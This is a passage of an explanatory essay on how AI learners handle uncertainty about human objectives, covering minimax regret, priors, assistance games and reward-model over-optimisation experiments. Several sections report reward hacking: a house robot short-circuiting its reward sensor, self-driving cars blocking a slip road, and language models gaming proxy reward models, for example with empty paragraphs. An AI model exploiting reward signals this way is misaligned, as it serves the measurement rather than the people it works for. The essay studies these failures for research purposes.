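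Another example from Eysenbach and colleagues shows how far a least favourable prior can be from a sensible belief. An agent picks a number from 0 to 20 and loses the squared distance to a hidden goal, which is either 0 or one of the numbers from 11 to 20. If all 11 goals are equally likely, the paper's formula gives 14 as the best pick (the text gives 16). The agent then loses about 27 on average, but 196 if the goal is 0. Picking 10 minimises the worst-case loss, at 100, but raises the average loss to about 44.

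The least favourable prior in this example puts probability one half on 0 and one half on 20. The other nine goals get probability zero, and the probability of 0 rises to more than five times its original value. An agent that picks 10 is acting as if it believed this prior, although there may be no reason to believe it. The prior reflects which goals could cause the learner the most regret, so it isn't evidence about what a person wants.

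### Does guarding against the worst case help in practice?

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* compares minimax policies with policies that are best under a uniform prior. With 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret. In a harder test with infinitely many five-state environments, the algorithm could only approximate the minimax policy, but the approximation was still the most robust policy overall across the six priors tested. These results support the minimax rule as protection against a badly chosen prior, but the uncertainty was again about environments, and the agent could learn about them as it acted.

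*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the rule to training. An agent may learn a proxy goal that agrees with the true goal in nearly all training levels, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. If the two goals differ in only 1% of levels, pursuing the proxy loses little on average. But the policy has high regret on those few levels, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret will choose them more often.

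In the Cheese in the Corner environment, all the regret-based methods led agents to the true goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, while training on randomly drawn levels did not. The adversary selected separating levels disproportionately often, except with one method in one other environment. The true goal is fixed throughout, and the designers can measure regret against it during training, at least approximately, whereas a value learner usually has no such measurement.

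### What the complete class theorem says

A minimax policy is often the best policy under some prior. A similar result holds for every admissible policy, by the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every objective and better under some.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states the simplest version, which assumes finitely many possible truths, finite losses and a decision-maker who can randomise. Every admissible rule then has the lowest average loss under some prior. Conversely, any rule with the lowest average loss under a prior that gives every truth a positive probability is admissible.

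This follows from treating each booking policy as a point, with its regret under U1 on the horizontal axis and under U2 on the vertical axis. Randomising between two policies adds the line segment between their points. Since no policy lies below and to the left of an admissible one, there is a straight line through the admissible point with every policy on or above it. The slope of this line gives the odds on U1. For asking, at (1, 1), the possible lines range from the one through (0, 10), where p = 0.9, to the one through (10, 0), where p = 0.1. No such line exists for hedging, at (4, 4), so hedging isn't best under any prior while asking is available.

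The converse requires every objective to have positive probability. Suppose the assistant could book the cheap trip on a website that never gives refunds, with a regret of 0 under U1 and 12 under U2. If p = 1, this booking is as good as a1. But a1 is never worse and is better under U2, so booking on that website is inadmissible.

With infinitely many possible truths, the theorem can fail even when each truth is a short list of numbers. Some admissible rules are then only limits of rules that are best under a prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the link between admissible rules and priors by allowing infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Duanmu and Roy also prove a result that needs no infinitesimals. If the truths form a compact space of the usual kind and losses vary continuously, a rule is best under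 some prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin under every truth. Reward functions on finitely many states form a compact set if their values lie between 0 and 1, but not if their values are unbounded.

The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use. Always booking the cheap trip is best for any p of 0.9 or more, so the assistant that learns nothing passes the test. The odds given by the slope also combine probability with the scale of each utility function. The theorem doesn't show that a good learner must have beliefs either, because the learner may only behave as if it had them.

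The essay *Complete Class* presents the theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual axioms. A forum post that Clifton coauthored argues that such results show only that people whose behaviour doesn't fit the Bayesian model are disposed to choose dominated options. The post adds that avoiding those options gives little guidance on what to do. The booking example supports the post's view, because the theorem rules out hedging, which the table of regrets had already ruled out, but doesn't settle whether to ask or guess.

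### When every policy looks terrible

Minimax regret needs a list of candidates, and an analyst who distrusts priors will be tempted to include everything. The rule then stops being useful. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves this using a measure called proportional regret:

(best achievable value − value of the policy) / (best achievable value − worst achievable value).

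It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it, so it avoids the problem that tripling U2 caused for worst-case regret. But like giving every candidate the same range, it depends on the worst available option.

If the candidates include both a reward R and its reverse, −R, the best policy for one is the worst for the other. A policy with a proportional regret of x under R therefore has 1 − x under −R, and one of these is at least one half. For example, if the assistant can't ask, hedging has a proportional regret of 0.4 under U1, so it has 0.6 under the reverse of U1. Turner concludes that if a learner can't find out which reward is true, every policy loses at least half of the achievable value in the worst case. This can happen with an ordinary set of candidates, such as all reward functions with values between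 0 and 1, which contains a reversed version of each of its members.

One half is only a lower limit on worst-case regret. Suppose an assistant chooses one of ten trips, and each trip's reward could be anything between 0 and 1. Whatever probabilities the assistant uses, it picks at least one of the trips no more than a tenth of the time. If that trip is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the assistant loses at least 90% of the achievable value on average. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore means choosing each trip with equal probability, which doesn't help the traveller.

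The theorem does not apply to an assistant that asks questions, because that assistant books different trips for different travellers. Its proportional regret is 0.1 under both U1 and U2. Regan and Boutilier's method, which starts with bounds and narrows them with questions, works for the same reason.

Later correction can also limit worst-case regret. Turner considers a supervisor who replaces the agent's policy with an optimal one after t steps. If the agent can always return to its starting point within k steps, its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is about 14%, even if every reward function is a candidate. The bound assumes that the supervisor can make any change and that the agent doesn't resist.

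The bound doesn't apply if the agent has to do something irreversible before the correction, such as buying a ticket it can't return. Turner finds worst-case regret too restrictive in such environments and moves away from it. Elsewhere in the thesis, he has the agent maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, which brings back a prior.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar limit from a different starting point. In its model, an agent receives a reward signal in each state, but the signal may differ from the true reward. For example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

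Suppose that any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible. Every world then has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the robot sees the same readings and behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues deduce that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes is no safer, since the cake readings might be the corrupt ones.

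They then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that high rewards are common, and that only a few states are corrupt. They study two Bayesian agents, one that maximises the expected reading and one that treats readings as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. In some problems with n possibly corrupt states, their worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where the highest reward is 1.

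The result is more surprising for the second agent, because it knows that readings can be wrong. After visiting every state, it has a favourite and stays there. But the same readings are also consistent with a world in which the favourite has the lowest true reward and another state has a true reward of 1. Only two readings have to be wrong for this to happen, and the agent never gets evidence of the error. The proof requires a prior that leaves the agent with a single favourite state. Almost all priors do, although some very uniform ones may not.

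For example, suppose ten rooms have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the readings of at most two rooms may have been swapped. A robot that stays in the room with the highest reading loses 0.9 per step if that room's true reward is 0.1. A robot that divides its time equally among the five rooms with the highest readings loses at most 0.38 per step, but it loses 0.2 even when every reading is correct, while the first robot then loses nothing.

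If the only possible error is a swap between the highest and lowest readings, staying in one room has the lower average regret unless the swap is more than about 28% likely. The Bayesian agents count as failures because the analyst judges them by their worst case. The agent that maximises expected true reward does as well as any agent could when judged by the average over its own prior. Everitt and colleagues suggest randomising among highly rated states as a partial remedy, provided good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

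Better evidence reduces worst-case regret more than randomising does. Suppose the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states, for instance from a person's actions or from stories, and corruption depends only on where the agent is when it receives the information. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can identify a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q different states, because most of those observations must be correct. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's worst-case regret per step then shrinks to zero. The agent still uses a prior, so the improvement comes entirely from the evidence. The researchers caution that these assumptions suit faulty sensors better than systematic human error.

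### Restricting the candidates is also a prior judgement

All the useful guarantees above depend on excluding some possibilities. Regan and Boutilier rely on bounds, and Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. An analyst who allows two corrupt states but not three has judged that three are too unlikely to matter. The guarantee doesn't cover a person whose objective is outside the allowed set, as with restricted candidate sets in the analysis of ambiguity.

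A list of candidates expresses this judgement more coarsely than a prior does, because each objective is either in or out. If U2 is on the list, an assistant that uses minimax regret asks the traveller, whether one traveller in ten or one in a million wants quick trips. If the analyst removes U2, the assistant books the cheap trip without asking. An assistant that minimised Bayesian regret would stop asking once the probability of U2 fell below 10%.

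Some methods fall between using a single prior and using worst-case regret. The analyst can give a range of priors and choose the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret under the worst prior in the range. If p is between 0.95 and 1, always booking the cheap trip has a Bayesian regret of at most 0.5, so the assistant needn't ask. If the range starts at 0.85, the maximum rises to 1.5 and asking is better.

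Another compromise, which *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* credits to Hodges and Lehmann (1952), sets a limit on worst-case regret and picks the policy with the best average performance within that limit. With p = 0.95 and a limit of 4, the assistant should book the cheap trip immediately a third of the time and otherwise ask. This gives a Bayesian regret of about 0.83, compared with 1 for always asking. Both methods use more of the analyst's beliefs than a list of candidates can express, but someone still has to choose the range of priors or the limit on regret.

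## What does each choice cost in computation and proof?

Computing the best policy under a prior over objectives takes too long except in small problems, so researchers approximate it or treat a single objective as known. Fixing the true objective also makes it easier to prove how quickly a learner improves and to measure its errors in experiments.

### Why beliefs make planning expensive

An assistant that knows the objective needs one good action for each situation, while an assistant with a prior needs one for each combination of situation and belief, because anything the person does can change its belief and therefore its best action. If it works with probabilities in steps of 10%, it has 11 possible beliefs about two candidate objectives, 92,378 about ten, and about 20 million about twenty. It also has to predict what it would learn from each of its own actions. This is a partially observable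 Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the planner can't see the whole state. The hidden part here is the person's objective.

The cooperative game between a human and a robot is harder still, because the human plans too. The robot can interpret her action only if it knows what she would have done with a different objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one can treat the pair as a single planner solving a POMDP. At each step, this planner picks an action for the robot and a rule that tells the human what to do under each candidate objective. With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| candidate objectives, the number of choices at each step is

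|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|.

Suppose a human and a robot cook together, and each can add one of two ingredients or do nothing. The planner has 27 choices per step with two possible recipes, 2,187 with six, and more than 10 billion with twenty.

### Leaving the human's part to the human

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the human's rules. Standard planning methods work backwards from the end of the game, using the Bellman update to calculate the value of each plan from the values of its continuations. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action a_R now and a continuation v(a_H) for each action the human might take. Because the human knows her objective, she can see which of her actions leads to the best continuation. The modified update is

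α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s') α_v(a_H)(s').

Here s includes the state of the kitchen and the human's objective, α_σ(s) is the value of plan σ from s, T is the probability of reaching s', and the sum is over s'. The maximum replaces the search through rules. For example, if the robot plans to make soup when the human adds tomatoes and a sandwich when she waits, a human who wants soup will add tomatoes, so the planner can ignore every rule under which she waits.

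Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The table shows their timings for the game with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

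With three recipes, the modified update is about 3,500 times as fast. It also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that the probability of each action depends on how valuable the actions are to her, as in the Boltzmann model. The planner then replaces the maximum with an average over her possible actions.

Solving the game properly improves performance. In a version with three ingredients, a human and robot who both played optimally always made the right recipe, while a robot that assumed the human was acting as if alone failed up to half the time. In one solution, a human who wanted a sandwich did nothing on her first turn, because adding an ingredient might have suggested soup.

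Large games remain hard to solve with the modified update because the planner still has to compare the robot's plans across many beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. Their alternative assumes that the robot will know the goal after one step, so it calculates the value of each position as if the goal were known and averages over goals only for the current step. This assumption is too optimistic in most problems. A booking assistant that planned this way might wait a day without asking anything, because it would expect to know the traveller's objective by then. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the assumption is correct, because the human's first informative action reveals the goal to a robot that expects her to communicate through that action. In these games, their method gives an optimal solution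 to the whole game.

Dropping the prior doesn't remove the computational difficulty. Without a prior, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a guarantee of only about 63% of what the best pair of policies could have earned. Even with ten possible preferences and three actions per player, there are about 1.6 million such pairs. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think is false. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from coordinating two players and would remain however the analyst treated the objective.

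### Planning with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up exact solutions to handle much larger problems. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each with one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point of reward, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

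The first experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The task was much harder when the learner didn't know the objective. PPO easily learnt to build a house when it knew the plan, but an assistant trained without the plan, using a version of PPO with memory, built none of the house. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learnt to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs: promising actions, the expected future reward, the likely goal, and the human's likely next action. A tree search then simulates sequences of actions, using these predictions in place of the rewards and human responses that the assistant can't observe. During training, the simulator picks a house from a dataset, so the program can compare the predicted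 goal with the actual plan.

The network predicts the type of block at each position separately, which takes about 11,000 probabilities, instead of storing one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This saves computation but loses information about how the blocks depend on each other. If a house is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can only give each block an even chance of being either. Once the human places a brick, the network can revise all its predictions.

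Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with two simulated humans, one that imitated recorded players and one that combined imitation with planning.

| Simulated human | Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 245 | – |
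| Imitation and planning | Trained to predict human actions | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation and planning | Also trained to copy an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference to AssistanceZero's performance, so most of the computation is needed for training. Real people needed significantly fewer actions when they built with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

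These results are good evidence that approximate planning under a prior can work on a large problem. They don't show that it beats reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out because they found it hard to apply here. The test houses also came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the scores are averages over the prior used in training. Someone building an unusual structure might get much less help.

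Modelling human behaviour takes further work. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour, using recordings of five people over 18 sessions. Models that assumed nearly optimal behaviour predicted real actions poorly and built houses much faster than people did.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

Goals expressed in ordinary language are harder to list than possible Minecraft houses. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) say in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for solving assistance games can't handle such goals. Their assistant, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few interpretations of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answer to a question under each interpretation to estimate the value of the information gained, and asks only if that value outweighs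 the burden on the user.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which keeps the calculation short but can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.

An analysis with a prior over objectives can also allow for users who correct mistakes afterwards. Suppose the booking assistant has even odds on U1 and U2, and the traveller can change a wrong booking at a loss of 1. Booking the cheap trip without asking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 on average, compared with 9 for asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking often had no advantage when mistakes were easy to correct.

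These savings come from replacing the prior with a few interpretations and a language model's scores. If none of the interpretations is right, the assistant may find no benefit in asking. Language models also simulated the users in these experiments, although REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulated one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) investigates how the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant works with real people.

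### Replacing the unknown objective with its average

An agent can use much less computation by averaging the candidate objectives and planning as if the average were the true one. The table compares regret under the averaged objective with regret under U1 and U2 when the booking assistant can't ask and p is 0.5.

| Action | Averaged payoff | Regret under the averaged objective | Regret under U1 | Regret under U2 | Bayesian regret |
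|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| a2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| hedge | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Hedging has no regret under the averaged objective, although it loses 4 whichever objective is true. Vanessa Kosoy explains why this happens in general in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Replacing an unseen reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, preserves the expected utility of every policy. It doesn't preserve Bayesian regret, because even the rewards of an agent that knows the truth from the start are calculated as if it didn't. In the booking example, this lowers that agent's payoff from 10 to 6.

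The difference between the two measures of regret is

E[max U(a)] − max E[U(a)] = 10 − 6 = 4,

where each maximum is over the actions a. Because it is the same for every action, hedging is still the best choice. But an analyst who sees a regret of zero will conclude that the assistant has nothing to gain from better information, when learning the objective would be worth up to 4.

Kosoy gives an example in which two equally likely worlds produce the same observations but have different right actions, so the agent cannot learn which action is right. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, both actions have an averaged reward of one half. Every policy then has zero regret under the averaged reward, even though it loses half a point per step on average under the true reward.

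Averaging only once causes another problem when the assistant can ask what the traveller wants. A traveller whose true objective was the average of U1 and U2 would choose the compromise, so asking would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, less than hedging immediately. The actual traveller will choose either the cheap or the quick trip, so asking is worth 9. To value the question correctly, the assistant has to average again after hearing the answer. The averaged reward then depends on everything the assistant has observed, so the assistant's belief is part of the state again. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm could need much more computation when given such a complicated reward.

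The shortcut is safe for choosing a policy if the learner will get no more evidence about the objective before its actions take effect, and the candidates' utilities are on a common scale. Eysenbach and colleagues' vehicles met the first condition, and REVOIR meets it when its next action will end the conversation. The shortcut isn't safe if more evidence is coming and the action is hard to undo. If the traveller will say tomorrow which trip she wants, the assistant shouldn't book a non-refundable compromise trip today.

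### What a fixed objective allows researchers to prove

If the true objective is fixed, every answer a person gives is evidence about the same unknown quantity, and a proof can show how quickly the evidence accumulates. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use this approach in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a human-written reward function, which may be wrong, and learn a correction from comparisons between episodes of behaviour. For example, a reward for high average speed on a motorway can lead self-driving cars to block the slip road to stop others joining. A correction that penalises blocking could fix this without replacing the whole reward.

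Their proof assumes that the true return of an episode is a weighted sum of known features, with a fixed but unknown list of weights w*. It has four main steps:

1. Use the comparisons so far to find a region that contains w* with high probability.
2. Discard every policy that couldn't be the best for any weights in the region.
3. Compare two of the remaining policies whose features differ in ways the algorithm is still unsure about.
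4. Show that these comparisons reduce the uncertainty quickly enough to limit the total regret.

When the algorithm knows how the environment responds to actions, its total regret over T rounds is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most a constant times

C₁(κ√λ W + κ√d + BW√d)√(Td).

Here d is the number of features, W and B limit the sizes of the weights and features, and λ is a constant used in fitting. C₁, which is at least 1, controls how readily the algorithm uses its preferred pair of policies in place of the most informative pair. κ is discussed below. The limit on total regret grows roughly as √T, so four times as many rounds allow only about twice as much regret, and the limit on average regret per round falls by about half.

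The result requires these assumptions:

- The true return is linear in features that the learner already knows.
- People's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one episode equal the difference in true return.
- The learner knows upper limits on the sizes of the weights and features.
- The learner knows the environment's dynamics. A second theorem removes this requirement, but its bound grows with the numbers of states and actions.
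- The algorithm can switch to the most informative pair of policies when its preferred pair isn't informative enough.

None of these is a prior over w*. The guarantee holds for every w* within the size limit, so it also bounds Bayesian regret under any prior on those weights. But the assumptions about features and comparisons provide much of what a prior might otherwise provide, because they leave the learner with a short list of numbers to estimate and a correct way to interpret each answer. If the traveller cares about something that isn't among the features, the theorem doesn't apply to her.

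The constants can also be very large. When one episode is much better than the other, people nearly always choose the better one, so their choice reveals little about the size of the difference. κ measures how little it reveals, and is about 5 when B × W is 1 and about 22,000 when B × W is 10. A bound that grows slowly with T can therefore still be too large to be useful for a realistic number of comparisons.

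The bound also doesn't show that starting from a written reward helps, since it matches an earlier result for learning from scratch, apart from constants, and is slightly looser. The evidence that it does help comes from experiments on traffic, insulin doses, pandemic restrictions and a small grid world. With three training runs for each method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that repairing the reward matched or beat every alternative they tried, and often needed many fewer comparisons.

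In these experiments, however, C₁ was zero, so the algorithm never searched for the most informative pair and the regret bound didn't apply. Searching would have been intractable with complex, nonlinear rewards. Another theorem shows that when C₁ = 0, once the learner's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as a reference policy supplied at the start. But that theorem assumes error-free preferences based on regret, while the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

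### Letting a known reward stand in for the person

Experiments on learning from comparisons can require thousands of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the answers from each environment's true reward instead of asking people, and used the same reward to score the learner. Researchers who train language models do something similar with a "gold" reward model, which supplies the answers in place of a person. This is the experimental version of conditional analysis, because the experimenter knows the true objective and the learner doesn't.

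Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

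The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

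Knowing the gold score also let the experimenters test explanations that they couldn't have tested with the proxy's score alone. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with the reward and the noise normally distributed and equal in variance, about half of any gain in the proxy's score would be real, so the gold score would never fall as the proxy's rose. It did fall, so simple noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

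*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the method in another setting, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, with and without label noise. The best gold score rises roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. The gold scores don't follow a normal distribution closely, especially in the tails, so theories that assume a normal distribution may be inaccurate when the system selects extreme responses.

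*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which the reward comes from a list of grading criteria. In one medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing as it had in the earlier results, although between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The experiment used two gold models from different families and checked them with a judge from another family. The gold models, the training method or the length of training could explain the difference, so neither pattern seems safe to generalize.

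A gold reward can't show whether the learner serves people, because the gold model may be wrong about what they want. Suppose a person values only the quality of an answer, while both the gold model and the proxy add half a point for each extra paragraph. A language model that learns to add four empty paragraphs gains 2 points from each model without helping the person, and this would count as a success in the experiment. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model, the proxies and the language models all came from the GPT-3 family, so the gold model may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than a person would have been.

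The simulated person also usually behaves more simply than a real one. Gao and colleagues' gold model always preferred the response with the higher score, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' simulated people made errors that exactly matched the learner's model of their behaviour. These tests can measure how well a learner copes with limited data, but they provide little evidence about what happens when its behaviour model is wrong.

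Repeating an experiment with several gold rewards would show how much the result depends on the choice of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small grid, so they could draw 500 random rewards and average their results over a prior. For language models, each new gold reward requires new labels, new proxies and more training, and gold models trained on similar human judgements may share the same errors. Experimenters therefore still need to test some results on people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.
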